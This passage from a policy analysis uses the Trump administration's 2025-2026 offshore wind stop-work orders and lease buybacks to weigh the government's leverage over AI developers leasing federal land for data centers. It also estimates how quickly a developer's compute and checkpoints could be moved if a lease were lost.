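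In December 2025 the department suspended five projects, including Revolution Wind again. Officials argued that the turbines could disrupt radar and asked for a 90-day pause. Lamberth let Revolution Wind resume in January, holding that the government could look for ways to reduce any new risk while work continued (E&E News' *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects*). In February he did the same for Sunrise Wind, which was 45 percent complete and had already cost $7 billion, according to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026).

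The administration began buying companies out of their offshore wind leases in March 2026. The first refund went to TotalEnergies, on the condition that it invest about $1 billion in American oil and gas (Department of the Interior, *Interior and TotalEnergies Agree to End Offshore Wind Projects* (2026)). Bluepoint Wind and Golden State Wind accepted similar terms in April. In June the Interior Department canceled four leases held by Invenergy, worth $765 million (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Erases Another $765 Million in Offshore Wind Leases* (2026)). By August the buybacks totaled nearly $4 billion, according to OPB's *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases* (2026).

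Companies that abandon federal leases don't normally get their money back. When Shell gave up its Arctic oil leases off Alaska in 2016, it absorbed a $2.1 billion loss, according to Canary Media's *Trump’s $1B offshore wind payout to TotalEnergies sparks legal concerns*.

Eight states sued over the payments in September 2026 (Brown, 2026, *CT sues Trump administration over payouts stopping offshore wind*). They argue that the department could cancel a lease only after holding a hearing and finding that continuing the lease would probably cause serious harm, and that it held no hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Laws the Trump Administration’s Offshore Wind Buyouts May Have Broken* describes this argument and the states' claim that the department failed to consult their governors.

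### What the wind cases suggest about leases

The government could not stop the wind farms that companies had largely built, and it paid to end leases on which companies had built little. This could somewhat reassure a lessee whose data center is nearly finished and whose lease has no revocation clause.

It is hard to tell how much the earlier threats contributed to the buyouts. According to the Santa Barbara Independent, the Golden State Wind settlement referred to classified Pentagon concerns that would have blocked the project, so the company may have thought its lease was worthless. But the Interior Department described the leases as impractical to develop without subsidies. If that was true, a full refund would have been attractive even without any threats.

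The payments are better evidence of how officials treat compensation. The total of nearly $4 billion did not deter officials, probably because it did not come out of their own budget. For example, the government agreed to pay Golden State Wind $120 million from the Judgment Fund, according to a complaint by the California Attorney General, though it is unclear whether the Interior Department will have to repay the fund. In the game above, officials who ignored compensation would evict a lessee even where the government had no right to revoke.

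That conclusion may not hold for the largest data centers. Taking the building and chips in the invented example would cost $4.6 billion, more than all the wind buybacks combined, and Paducah is supposed to cost over $100 billion. Congress might well react to payments of that size. Farah reports that the wind deals have already led to a formal investigation by Democratic lawmakers.

Three differences limit the comparison with land leases:

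- The stop-work orders were acts of a regulator, which judges could review and suspend. A military department that had kept the right to revoke at will could end a data center lease without having to justify it in the same way.
- A refund of lease payments satisfied the wind companies, but it would not satisfy a lessee that had already built a data center.
- Delay could be even more expensive for a data center. In the invented example, the building and chips earn about $3 million a day, and the chips lose value while they stand idle.

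These cases and the golf course lease, which the Interior Department ended for default and partly replaced a few months later, suggest that companies should not assume officials will avoid a costly or legally weak action. A lender would have good reason to set *p* higher in 2026 than in 2024.

### Who gains leverage over whom

The best support for the view that hosting AI facilities on federal land gives the government leverage over frontier developers is that an agency can demand conditions before it signs a lease. President Biden's 2025 order, since revoked, would have required developers on leased federal sites to evaluate the national security implications of their models. A company that badly wants land and power might accept such a condition in a lease, though it would fight the same rule in Congress or in court.

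The government can also make threats much smaller than eviction, such as refusing to approve a new tenant or to lease the next parcel, and these are more credible. At Portsmouth, the Energy Department would lose almost nothing by withholding a second batch of land, so a developer counting on that land would have to take the threat seriously.

Stacie Pettyjohn, director of the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that the Air Force might be giving up land that the government "will actually never get control over again". She also worried about espionage and sabotage by people with access to the bases, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers*.

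Pettyjohn's warning goes too far as a statement of law, because the government keeps title to the land and the leases expire. It is more plausible as a prediction of what officials will do, since a base may come to rely on the site's power plant in emergencies and a classified program may come to rely on the site's computers. In the game above, raising the cost of a lost supplier from $0.3 billion to $1.5 billion would turn the government's gain from evicting into a loss of $0.6 billion. The government would then back down even though it could revoke the lease without paying anything.

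The Army's latest request, which includes power plants and Top Secret campuses, encourages this kind of dependence. The Air Force has been more careful. Its offer does not commit it to buying anything from the projects, and a base that never became a customer could evict the company without losing a supplier.

Bargaining power would also shift over the life of a lease. Economists who study foreign investment describe an "obsolescing bargain", in which a mining company, for example, can insist on good terms before it digs but loses much of its bargaining power once it has paid for a mine it cannot move. A data center lessee is in a similar position once it has put up the building. But AI chips become commercially obsolete within a few years, and the site is worth little unless someone buys new ones. Each time the chips need replacing, the companies can ask for better terms or put the new chips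 somewhere else.

Pettyjohn's concern therefore fits an old, well-connected facility that serves the base, and the opposite view fits a company still competing for land. Neither fits a mere tenant like OpenAI very well, whose exposure depends mainly on how much of its computing is on the site.

### How much computing is on one site, and how fast it could move

Frontier developers generally don't publish how their computing is divided among sites, so outsiders can only guess how much of it is on federal land. OpenAI is renting a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, where 189 acres, about 6.5 percent of the land, are federal. If the computing were spread evenly over the campus, a crude assumption, about 0.65 gigawatts would be on the federal part. The data centers planned at Savannah River and Paducah are larger than that, but neither has a named tenant yet.

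If a developer loses a share *s* of its computing and spreads the loss evenly, its work takes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as long. Losing 10 percent would stretch a 90-day training run to 100 days, and losing half would stretch it to 180. In practice, the developer would probably protect its most important run by taking chips from smaller experiments or customers, and would then lose revenue instead of time.

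This arithmetic is too optimistic if the lost site held the developer's largest cluster. A big training run needs chips connected by very fast networks, and the same number of chips scattered over ten small sites may not be able to run it. Developers can train one model across several data centers, as Google did with its early Gemini models, but they have to plan for it.

The speed of a move depends on what has to move:

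- **The model.** A full training checkpoint for a model with one trillion parameters takes up roughly 14 terabytes. Over a 100-gigabit link, the developer could copy it to another site in about 20 minutes.
- **The work.** The developer might restart the run within days if it had suitable chips elsewhere, but renting them could take months.
- **The chips.** Trucks could carry them to another state in a few days, but they would need a building with enough power and liquid cooling. If no such building was free, the developer might have to wait a year or more for a new one.

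If the government alleged a default, a developer with chips elsewhere could use the lessee's cure period, and any lawsuit over possession, to move its work before losing access to the site. If the government could revoke the lease at will without notice, the developer might have no warning and would need to keep copies of its checkpoints off the site from the start.
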